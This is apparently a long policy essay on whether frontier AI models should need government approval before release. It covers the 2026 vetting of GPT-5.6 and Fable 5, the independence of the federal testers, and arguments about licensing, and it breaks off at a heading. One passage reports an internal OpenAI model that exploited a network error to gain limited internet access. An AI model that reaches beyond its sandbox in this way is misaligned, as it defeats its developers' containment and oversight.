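OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-5.6, without any legal order. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had abilities like those of Mythos.

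OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26. The administration was to approve customers case by case, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* called the administration's criteria unclear. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that such a process should not become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

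On July 8 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a public launch, which followed the next day. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had done more testing in the meantime, and OpenAI's engineers were in Washington to answer questions. A White House official disputed the report, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He expected the process to go more smoothly for the next model.

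### The August framework

The administration finished the voluntary program in early August and invited AI companies to the White House to discuss it, but CBS News could not get details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would exempt models whose weights anyone can download. These models were less capable than the best closed ones, but their releases are the hardest to reverse because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

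The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second point matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute had also tested Fable's safeguards before launch.

Officials appear to have kept up the practice after the summer. In September they added a voluntary safety accord with the leading companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford still considered the practice in use in December, when they wrote that Schiff's licensing bill would turn the administration's current practice into law.

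### The dispute over de facto approval

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he writes that the administration now determines what standards the models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He regards the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, reached a similar conclusion in FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), adding that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

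The administration says companies decide for themselves. The official who disputed the "green light" told Axios that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies." Sacks wrote in June that the order should apply only to models that greatly advance cyber ability, and the White House science office denied that it was overseeing all new models. Sacks still opposed an "FDA for AI." He put the American lead over China at only six to nine months in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

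The administration is legally right about GPT-5.6, since OpenAI could have released it to everyone on June 26 without breaking any licensing rule. But OpenAI might then have received a letter like Anthropic's. Kessler, the head of export controls, made that risk explicit in July when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the June order. His warning gives companies a strong reason to wait for consent.

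Fear of export controls cannot explain everything OpenAI did. According to Axios's source, the company was already working with officials on the launch before Anthropic withdrew its models, and both companies had supported voluntary vetting in May. "De facto approval" still fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI held back a product it wanted to sell until officials were satisfied. Fable's case differs because the June 12 letter imposed an actual license requirement under a law written for exports. Lutnick said his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Axios's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

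### What a licensing statute would have added

The two companies had little of what a licensing statute normally provides. Such a statute sets out what a company must show, how long the agency has to answer and how to challenge a refusal. It also requires the agency to keep a record and give reasons.

| Usual feature of a licensing statute | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None for lifting the controls | None for approving customers or a public launch |
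| Deadline | None; the controls lasted 18 days | None; the limited preview lasted 13 days |
| Record | Private letters and an unpublished risk assessment | Private talks and undisclosed changes to the product |
| Reasons | No specific details in the June 12 letter | General security concerns |
| Appeal | Negotiation, a license application or a lawsuit | No formal decision to appeal |

The arrangement is also unusual in that a developer may release its model unless the government acts, as under an emergency-order law, but bears the burden of proof once the government does act. After the Commerce Department sends a letter, the developer has to satisfy officials before foreigners can use the model again, and no public standard specifies how much evidence is enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would instead have to justify its order at a hearing.

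Companies have limited recourse in court. The 2018 export law exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency's reasoning. A plaintiff can still argue that the department exceeded its powers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada made that argument in a suit challenging the June 12 letter, according to Mayer Brown.

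Conner worries most about favoritism. He points out that officials could secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other, or delay one company's model while approving a rival's. His examples are hypothetical, but the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, which led some observers to suspect that the government had singled the company out. Such a suspicion would be easier to test if the government published its criteria and reasons. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

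Under the informal process, both companies at least reached a broad release in under three weeks, while an understaffed licensing agency could take months. A statute would not necessarily fix the other problems. The 2023 Blumenthal-Hawley framework, for example, had no deadline and no appeal. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

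### The independence of the federal testers

All of this depends heavily on CAISI, the small office that tested both companies' models. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the White House was planning to bring in three senior CAISSI officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, who head the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

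On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026). Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Officials in a dispute with a company could also exaggerate a bad result.

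The center has always been close to political control because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the letters to Anthropic and negotiated with Altman. Even the drug and nuclear regulators, which have their own statutes, have come under political pressure. Published test results would help outsiders notice interference, but the center has stopped releasing its research. Members of Congress began asking why in August.

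Some people expect closer ties to the president to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its last director resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute is filling in.

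## The case for requiring approval before release

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its public launch. Supporters of a license want the government to decide before the launch and to refuse approval if the evidence is inconclusive. They argue that some harms are irreversible, that developers will produce better evidence if they cannot release a model without it, and that whoever imposes a risk on others should justify it first.

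### Harms that nobody can undo

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic that contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the 234 gallons that remained. A similar search for a dangerous AI model could fail because anyone who has the file can make more copies. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, makes this comparison in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* and asks how anyone would "recall bytes".

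Anderljung and colleagues call the difficulty of stopping a model's capabilities from spreading the proliferation problem. In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, which meant that far more people could misuse one than build one. That February, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Even without a leak, other developers commonly matched or improved on a newly announced result within one or two years.

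The same concern, along with the internal use of models, gives them a reason to license development as well as release. Thieves can steal a model before its release, possibly before the developer has discovered what it can do. A development license could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each large training run. They would reserve licensing for the most dangerous work, and in 2023 they thought it could be excessive for the models that existed then.

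A regulator that decides before release avoids the harm that withdrawing a product can do to people who depend on it. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, describe what happened when Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, in early 2023. Many users had come to depend on these products and were distressed to lose them. The two law professors think the authority was right to act, but they call its position a "double bind", since leaving the products in use would have harmed people too.

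The argument that release is irreversible is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, and no user kept a copy. But a shutdown does not erase what users have already obtained, such as instructions for making a pathogen. Supporters' argument is therefore strongest for models with published weights and for harms that a few uses could cause.

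Requiring a license before release also limits what people can learn about a model, because some dangers appear only in use. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a company must deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of the model's abilities. A limited license, like the tiers four senators proposed in 2024, would provide some of that information at lower risk. Carpenter and Ezell see value in starting with lighter rules and learning from them, but they concede that the worst harms could occur before regulators have learned enough.

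### How sure a regulator should be

If the possible harm is large and permanent, a regulator should demand more certainty before allowing a release. A simple rule shows how much more. Let p be the probability that a model is safe, B the benefit of releasing it if it is safe, and H the harm if it is not. Not releasing it counts as zero. Release is worthwhile on average if

pB − (1 − p)H > 0, which means p > H/(B + H).

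If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, release is justified only if the model is more than 99 percent likely to be safe, since 99/(1 + 99) = 0.99. If harm and benefit are equal, anything above 50 percent is enough.

Suppose the tests are inconclusive, and experts can say only that the probability of safety is between 95 and 99.5 percent. If H is 99 times B, neither the developer nor officials can show whether the model meets the 99 percent threshold, so the party that bears the burden of proof loses.

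| Harm if unsafe, as a multiple of benefit if safe | Probability of safety required | Outcome if the developer bears the burden | Outcome if the government bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | Release | Release |
| 99 | 99% | No release | Release |
| 999 | 99.9% | No release | No release |

Supporters would put the burden of proof on the developer because wrongly releasing a model can do more harm than wrongly refusing one. Suppose a safe model would bring a benefit B and an unsafe one would do harm equal to 99B. If the model has a 95 percent chance of being safe, releasing it loses 4B on average. If the chance is 99.5 percent, refusing release gives up an average gain of only 0.5B. A regulator that considers both probabilities equally likely should refuse.

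On the same evidence, release becomes the better choice once H falls below about 35 times B. The burden of proof changes the outcome only when H is between 19 and 199 times B. Below that range, the developer can prove its case even if the true probability is only 95 percent, and above it, the government can justify a block even if the true probability is as high as 99.5 percent.

Both quantities depend on what would happen if approval were refused. A refusal usually delays a model rather than blocking it permanently, so the public may lose only some months of benefit, which strengthens the case for waiting. But refusal prevents less harm if a rival is going to release an equally dangerous model anyway. Suppose 70 percent of the expected harm would occur regardless. The harm H then falls from 99 to about 30 times the benefit B, and release becomes the better choice. This holds only if the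 rival's model would bring the danger without the benefits, because B also shrinks if it would bring both.

The rule also gives extreme answers when the assumed harm is extreme. If H is a million times B, the developer needs to show a 99.9999 percent probability of safety, which no test of a frontier model could establish. Carpenter and Ezell warn regulators against this kind of reasoning, arguing that imagining the end of the world does not by itself justify the strictest rule and that a regulator should also consider how people would respond to an emerging disaster. Nobody has measured H or p for a frontier model, so the rule mainly shows which quantities the two sides would have to disagree about.

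### Evidence that developers would not otherwise produce

A company deciding for itself whether to release a model would consider a smaller potential loss than the public faces, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a safe model would earn its developer $10 billion and benefit the public by the same amount, while a disaster would cost the public $990 billion but the developer only the $30 billion that the company is worth. The developer gains on average from releasing the model once it is more than 75 percent confident that the model is safe, but the public gains on average only above 99 percent. Without regulation, the developer has little financial reason to pay for the tests that would raise confidence from 75 to 99 percent.

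Requiring approval holds a product to a higher standard than the firm would set for itself. In a 2007 mathematical model of approval by the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting, the firm starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does, but both see the results of every experiment. Carpenter and Ezell explain that most of the cost of approval comes from these experiments rather than from the agency's decision. They add that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, which gives the companies a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that must approve the next one. Frontier developers also depend on a steady stream of new models, so a licensing requirement could give them the same incentive.

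The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that requiring approval can produce knowledge about a whole industry. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. By contrast, when AI companies hire people to attack their models, the companies choose the methods and the measures of success. The institute also thinks that regulators have the most power just before a product enters the market, and that large technology companies can treat later fines as a cost of business.

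A study cited by Carpenter and Ezell supports requiring approval before release. Companies whose drugs the FDA approved in 2008 had committed to 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. The companies already had permission to sell, so the agency had lost its best means of pressing them to finish the studies.

A government could demand evidence without the power to refuse release, as under S. 2938. A veto gives the developer a stronger reason to test thoroughly, but also a stronger reason to hide a bad result. Carpenter and Ting's model excludes that possibility by assuming the regulator sees every experiment, but an AI developer can run tests in private and report only the ones that went well. A licensing agency would therefore need staff who could repeat the tests and access to the developer's records.

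The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks FDA methods suit particular applications better than general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. Its argument supports requiring evidence before a medical chatbot goes on sale more directly than it supports licensing the model the chatbot runs on.

### Justifying a risk before imposing it

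Malgieri and Pasquale would make a high-risk AI system unlawful until its provider had shown that it was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its use and open to correction. They argue that courts and government agencies have to give reasons for their decisions, and that companies whose systems increasingly govern parts of ordinary life should face a similar requirement. They also think some wrongs are too serious for compensation to put right.

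Malgieri and Pasquale use Parkinson's disease as an example. Researchers found that people who searched for the disease on Bing tended to have slight tremors in their mouse movements, which only machine learning could detect. Under a licensing system, a health care provider could use this finding to offer early diagnosis, while a company that wanted to discriminate against sick people could not lawfully make the inference. Without licensing, regulators would have to discover each abuse after it happened. Malgieri and Pasquale also propose publishing each provider's justification, or a summary, so that people could challenge it.

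They wrote mainly about European law and high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The principle also applies to frontier models, since a cyberattack or epidemic that a model made possible could harm people who never used it. But developers would find it much harder to justify a product with no single purpose.

Opponents can answer that nearly every new product imposes some risk on strangers. The law does not require a programmer to justify a web browser before publishing it, even though an undiscovered flaw may expose millions of people. Supporters therefore need to specify how severe a risk must be before approval is required. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with the largest companies, and mention systems that affect more than a million people, but they acknowledge that a small company can also build a dangerous system.

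Refusing a license also affects people who had no say in the decision. If a model would have helped chemists find a drug two years sooner, the patients who died waiting never agreed to the delay. Supporters of licensing can reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which many people believe. Anyone who rejects that distinction has to return to comparing H with B.

### Supporters and their demands in 2025 and 2026

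The clearest supporters of licensing in Congress are Adam Schiff, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who sponsored the 2026 licensing bills. Since 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal have asked for mandatory testing and a plan that might lead to licensing.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call on Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data. "Regulatory debt" is their term for the problems that build up when officials govern new technology with laws written for something else, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June. An agency that enforces testing rules has less power than a licensing agency unless it can also refuse a release.

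Few heads of AI companies now call for licensing. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency.

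### Public opinion on testing before release

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want advanced AI tested before release, but most of the questions describe something weaker than a license. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Sixty-five percent preferred requiring companies to submit their models for government safety review before release, and 22 percent preferred voluntary review. On a question that mentioned a process "similar to how new drugs are reviewed", 68 percent chose a formal review before wide release and 20 percent chose light-touch oversight. Seventy-one percent supported a bill requiring companies to conduct their own safety tests, and 13 percent opposed it. None of these questions specified what should happen to a model that failed.

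In the AIPI question closest to the burden of proof, 82 percent of respondents agreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. The question included no opposing argument. When asked to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and mandatory safety measures, 66 percent chose the safety measures and 21 percent chose the ban.

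A poll of 1,690 adults a week later did include a question about blocking a release. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80 percent would let the federal government block a system "found to pose a risk", and that 89 percent wanted independent review before deployment. But the question about blocking was about a system whose risk had already been found, so a person could answer yes and still want the government to prove its case, as the FRONTIER Act would require.

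Other surveys measured support for rules closer to licensing, but for different kinds of AI. CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, found that 79 percent of respondents favored requiring AI programs that make decisions to "pass a government test before they can be put into use", compared with 81 percent in 2024. Its question covered bias and security flaws, not the catastrophic risks of frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent supported FDA-style approval for certain AI systems, and a later poll in which 70 percent did.

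People who support testing do not always trust the government to do it. Gallup found that 72 percent wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests before release, while 54 percent wanted the US government to write the rules for AI companies. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, as of February, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

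## The case against requiring approval before release

Many opponents of licensing accept that frontier models can be dangerous. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calls the cybersecurity worries about Claude Mythos legitimate. But in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), he argues that a government veto over releases would delay useful products and invite political interference, while people who wanted a dangerous model could still get one from abroad.

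### The uncounted cost of delay

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by withholding a beneficial one. The first mistake leaves victims whom reporters can interview and a file with an official's signature on it. The second is much harder to see. If a patient dies while a good drug is awaiting approval, the disease is recorded as the cause of death, and the family may never learn that the drug existed. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to ask for another study before approving a product.

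Economists have argued since the 1970s that delays in drug approval cause harm for which regulators often escape blame. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) applied this argument to AI when the White House was considering a veto over new models. Suppose an agency holds back a model for six months, and criminals find a flaw in a hospital's software that the model would have found first. The hospital will blame the criminals or its software supplier, and probably nobody will blame the agency. An article in Lawfare adds that slower innovation now also means slower progress later, because new ideas build on earlier ones.

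Supporters of licensing compare harm (H) with benefit (B), and the same comparison can show how much this bias matters. If H is nine times B, release is worthwhile once the model is more than 90 percent likely to be safe. An official who takes full account of the harm but only a tenth of the benefit will require a likelihood of 9/(9 + 0.1), or about 98.9 percent. The agency would then refuse every model whose likelihood of being safe is between 90 and 98.9 percent, and on average each refusal would leave the public worse off. The one-tenth figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured how heavily an AI regulator would discount the benefits.

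Any agency with the power to refuse approval would probably have some bias toward caution, though supporters of licensing can argue that it would be weaker for AI. A frontier developer knows what a delay costs and can complain loudly. Its customers lose only the improvement, because they can keep using the previous model. Officials may also be harder to blame for a bad approval, because a cyberattack often leaves no sign of which model the attacker used. But drug companies complain too, and a developer lobbies mostly to protect its own revenue. The bias does the most damage when a model can't be released until the agency answers, because officials can then avoid the risk of approving it by not deciding.

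Helen Toner, the interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Politico that a barrier to release would lengthen the period in which a company uses an advanced model internally and independent experts cannot examine it. Her objection applies to any license that covers only release. A license to develop models could address it, but would also give officials control over research.

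### Review times and the lead over open models

Castro notes that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, whereas AI companies often develop a model in months. Federal policymakers have considered much shorter reviews for AI. Warner's bill would require 45 days of access before release, and the White House's draft order in May allowed up to 90.

Even 90 days is long compared with the lead of the best closed models over the best ones that anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured that lead with an index of general ability. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1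 and was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4.

These dates imply that Fable 5.1 came out on September 1. The table shows what would have happened if an American license had required a review starting that day and Moonshot had kept to its schedule.

| Length of review | Release of the American model | Compared with the free Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
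| None | September 1 | 64 days earlier |
| 45 days | October 16 | 19 days earlier |
| 90 days | November 30 | 26 days later |
| 184 days | March 4, 2027 | 120 days later |

With a 90-day review, people anywhere could have downloaded a model of roughly equal ability almost four weeks before Anthropic could sell its own. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag between closed and open models at about four months, in which case the review would end about a month before a comparable open model appeared. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. And a general index doesn't show whether two models are equally good at designing a pathogen.

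An American licensing requirement could not stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China. Congress could forbid American companies to host or use an unlicensed foreign model, but the ban would mainly affect companies that obey the law. Castro compares it to restrictions on encryption, which would do little to stop determined criminals from getting encryption elsewhere. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

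A licensing requirement would be especially awkward for American companies that publish weights. Amazon released its Ergo model on December 1, about 175 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure. Under a licensing requirement, Amazon would have had to wait for permission to publish a model that scored lower than Kimi, a Chinese model already available for free. Refusing permission would have protected the public only from dangerous abilities that Ergo had and Kimi lacked.

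Supporters of licensing can also cite these numbers. For those 64 days, no free model matched Fable 5.1's overall score. If a review finds a weakness in a model's safeguards during that time, the developer can fix it before the public launch. Meanwhile, trusted partners can use the model to repair software before attackers have anything as good. A fixed 45-day review would delay each release by 45 days but would not lengthen the gap between releases if the developer kept working on the next model. If foreign companies train partly on the outputs of American models, delaying an American release could also delay theirs. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is skeptical of new AI regulation in general but considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

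Reviewing every update is much harder to defend. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson note that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many formal assessments would be obsolete before anyone finished them. They also expect each required signature to give opponents of AI another chance to block it. This objection is strongest against a license that treats each version as a new product. Congress could limit review to models that are much more capable than their predecessors, but someone would have to decide how large an increase in capability should trigger review.

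### Models as general-purpose tools

Thierer and Chilson wrote their critique after the May 2023 Senate hearing where Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency. They observe that the United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software and computers, and has relied instead on lawsuits, consumer protection and rules for particular uses. In their view, a new agency makes sense when a problem needs expertise that no existing body has. AI systems share a technical core, but knowing how to judge one in a car is of little use in judging one in a music app, and existing agencies already know about cars and medical devices. An agency in charge of all uses of AI would have to regulate the whole economy, and they call it a "shadow legislator".

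Their point is much stronger against a regulator for every use of AI than against one that examines a few frontier models for help with weapons or hacking. There, core technical expertise may be most of what an agency needs. But Stanford University's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that even "dangerous capabilities" is hard to define in practice. The American Enterprise Institute argues that certification would provide at most a false sense of security, because even developers cannot predict all of their models' failures.

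Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues for open models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can guarantee will never cause harm. A regulator who insisted on such a guarantee would have to limit the public to a restricted service, while employees of a few companies would still have the full model. If AI becomes very powerful, he argues, those companies would hold dangerous power over everyone else, and the board that licensed them might be the most powerful group in the world. He would rather give many people access to strong models, so that outside experts in security and biology can find threats and build defenses.

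Howard wants the law to regulate what people do with models. He would make users liable for harm and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He would also require careful safety checks before some of those connections are made. But he objects to prior review of the model itself, because he believes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity."

That claim has become harder to defend since 2023, because companies now train models to act as agents. Lorica describes an internal OpenAI model that exploited a network error in September 2026 and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. Such incidents can do harm before any customer uses the model. But they don't show that a license is the right remedy, and Lorica prefers specific security requirements and outside testing.

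Howard predicted that volunteers could train large models by pooling their gaming computers, and that governments could then enforce computing limits only by watching everyone's machines. So far, the leading open-weight models that Raschka describes have come from large organizations such as Moonshot and Amazon, which are easier for a government to find than volunteers.

### The First Amendment and prior restraint

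Castro argues that a model is an information product, closer to software or a book than to a pill. American law punishes some harmful speech, such as fraud and defamation, after publication. It sets a much higher bar for prior restraints, which are rules or orders that prevent publication. Thierer and Chilson reason that if code is speech, "algorithms are speech" too.

Courts have accepted part of this reasoning. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a license to export Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that his source code, the version that people write and read, was speech. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999 but did not extend its ruling to object code, the version that only machines normally read. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's ruling for a rehearing that never took place, so the ruling does not bind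 other courts.

Two appeals courts later took a middle position. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as partly speech but upheld an order against posting it online.

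None of these cases was about a trained model. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) say the First Amendment status of software and model development is unsettled. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which Mark and Scher compare to object code. They also expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model as that person's speech. Even if the First Amendment covers models, they think approval rules would probably survive as an "administrative" prior restraint, meaning a licensing procedure with safeguards for the applicant. They are not neutral, because they consider approval regulation sound policy, but they acknowledge that agencies may be too slow to regulate AI.

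A licensing law that puts the burden of proof on the developer could violate the First Amendment. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film licensing system, holding that a censor must go to court promptly and prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film. Judges might apply the same rule to frontier models. But in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require those procedures for park permits, because officials granted them without regard to what the applicant wanted to say. It required only adequate standards and access to the courts.

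The legality of a license for frontier models could depend on whether judges think officials are assessing what a model does or what it says. A test of whether an AI agent can break into a network looks like a test of function. A test of whether a model explains how to culture a pathogen is harder to classify, because the danger is in the text. A license that also considered political bias or misinformation would be the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote about a bill that relies on voluntary standards and recommended content-neutral rules limited to a short list of catastrophic harms. Following that advice would also help a licensing bill survive in court.

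### Political use of the power to refuse

An agency with good legal standards could still use delay to punish a company. Castro asks how the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department would have gone if the government could have delayed all of the company's commercial releases. He expects companies would compete partly on their relations with officials. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions. The first demands might serve the public, but later ones could restrict speech.

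Juan Londoño of Cato expects any vetting agency to become politicized, and thinks the risk is greater for AI because people use it to create expressive works. Yet in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he concludes that the informal controls of June 2026 might be worse than an "FDA for AI", because a licensing law would at least require officials to give public reasons and allow appeals. He still opposes FDA-style approval and wants Congress to pass a narrower law. In October, in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, he called limits on the government's power to sanction AI companies equally urgent.

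His comparison weakens the political objection, because it shows that officials can pressure developers even when no license is required. But it assumes that Congress would write those protections into the law, and they would do little for a developer whose application the agency never answered.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

In June 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that a rule allowing only licensed companies to build the most advanced models could work. Malicious developers would ignore the rule, they argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, so governments would have to monitor datacenters. That would require more and more surveillance as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of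 44. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $23 million seven years later.

Some critics of licensing gave the example of Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, which was trained on 384 chips for 60 days. That is about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the cloud prices they listed. They estimated that a bulk discount would bring the cost below $1 million. They concluded that licensing would help for "at most" a few years before too many people could afford to build a dangerous model.

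Narayanan and Kapoor also thought a license would make some risks worse by concentrating the market in a few providers. If thousands of apps depend on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If many employers use the same model to screen résumés, an applicant it rejects may have nowhere else to apply. The few providers would also gain influence over what people can say and what they come to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted academics, companies and nonprofits to build and test advanced models instead.

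The critique's two claims, that a license would be easy to evade and that it would leave the technology to a few companies, are in some tension. If anyone could evade the license and build a leading model, the technology would not be limited to a few companies. Both claims can be true only if the license stops law-abiding developers but not others. That could happen with older capabilities, which become cheap to reproduce, but it is less likely at the frontier, where few organizations can afford to build the newest models. The monoculture argument is also weaker against a license like Schiff's, under which any company could train a model and then apply to release it.

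Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have changed their minds. Their post had no revision note as of April 2026. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they again opposed limiting who may have powerful models and argued for making society more resilient to misuse.

### Objections that better drafting could meet

Congress could write a license that avoids several of these problems. Carpenter and Ezell's warning that approval regulation fits frontier AI poorly covers only regulation "simplistically applied". A law could list the dangers that justify a refusal, and require written reasons and a quick court hearing. It could exempt models no more dangerous than those already free to download, though the exemption would let through more models each time a foreign company published stronger weights. It could also expire after a few years, which would answer the complaint in Lawfare that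 policy experiments tend to become permanent. Just Security describes the cyber benchmark in Trump's June order as a foundation for narrow mandatory review, because officials could measure whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

Other objections apply to any license that can stop a release. It will delay some safe models, and officials will have more reason to fear approving a dangerous model than refusing a safe one. It cannot bind developers abroad unless their governments cooperate. It gives the government some leverage over companies, even if Congress carefully limits the grounds for refusal. The constitutional objection may also apply to every license that puts the burden of proof on the developer, but only if courts treat models as speech and apply the film-censorship rule to them.

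Dean Ball, who criticized the government's unwritten requirements in June, still supports some regulation of frontier AI. He and Kevin Frazier had earlier proposed a short "kick the tires" period before release, according to Lawfare. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. Such a law could also cover the internal use that concerns Toner, without requiring official approval for each release.

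## The case for oversight in which the government must justify a block

A third group of proposals would let frontier developers release models without prior approval, but would require them to publish safety plans, test their models, report serious incidents and submit to audits. Officials who wanted to block a release would have to show why the model was too dangerous.

California and New York already require developers to disclose but not to obtain approval. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with laws on safety plans and incident reports. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers in California must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a model. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces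 an imminent threat.

### Reasons to let developers release first

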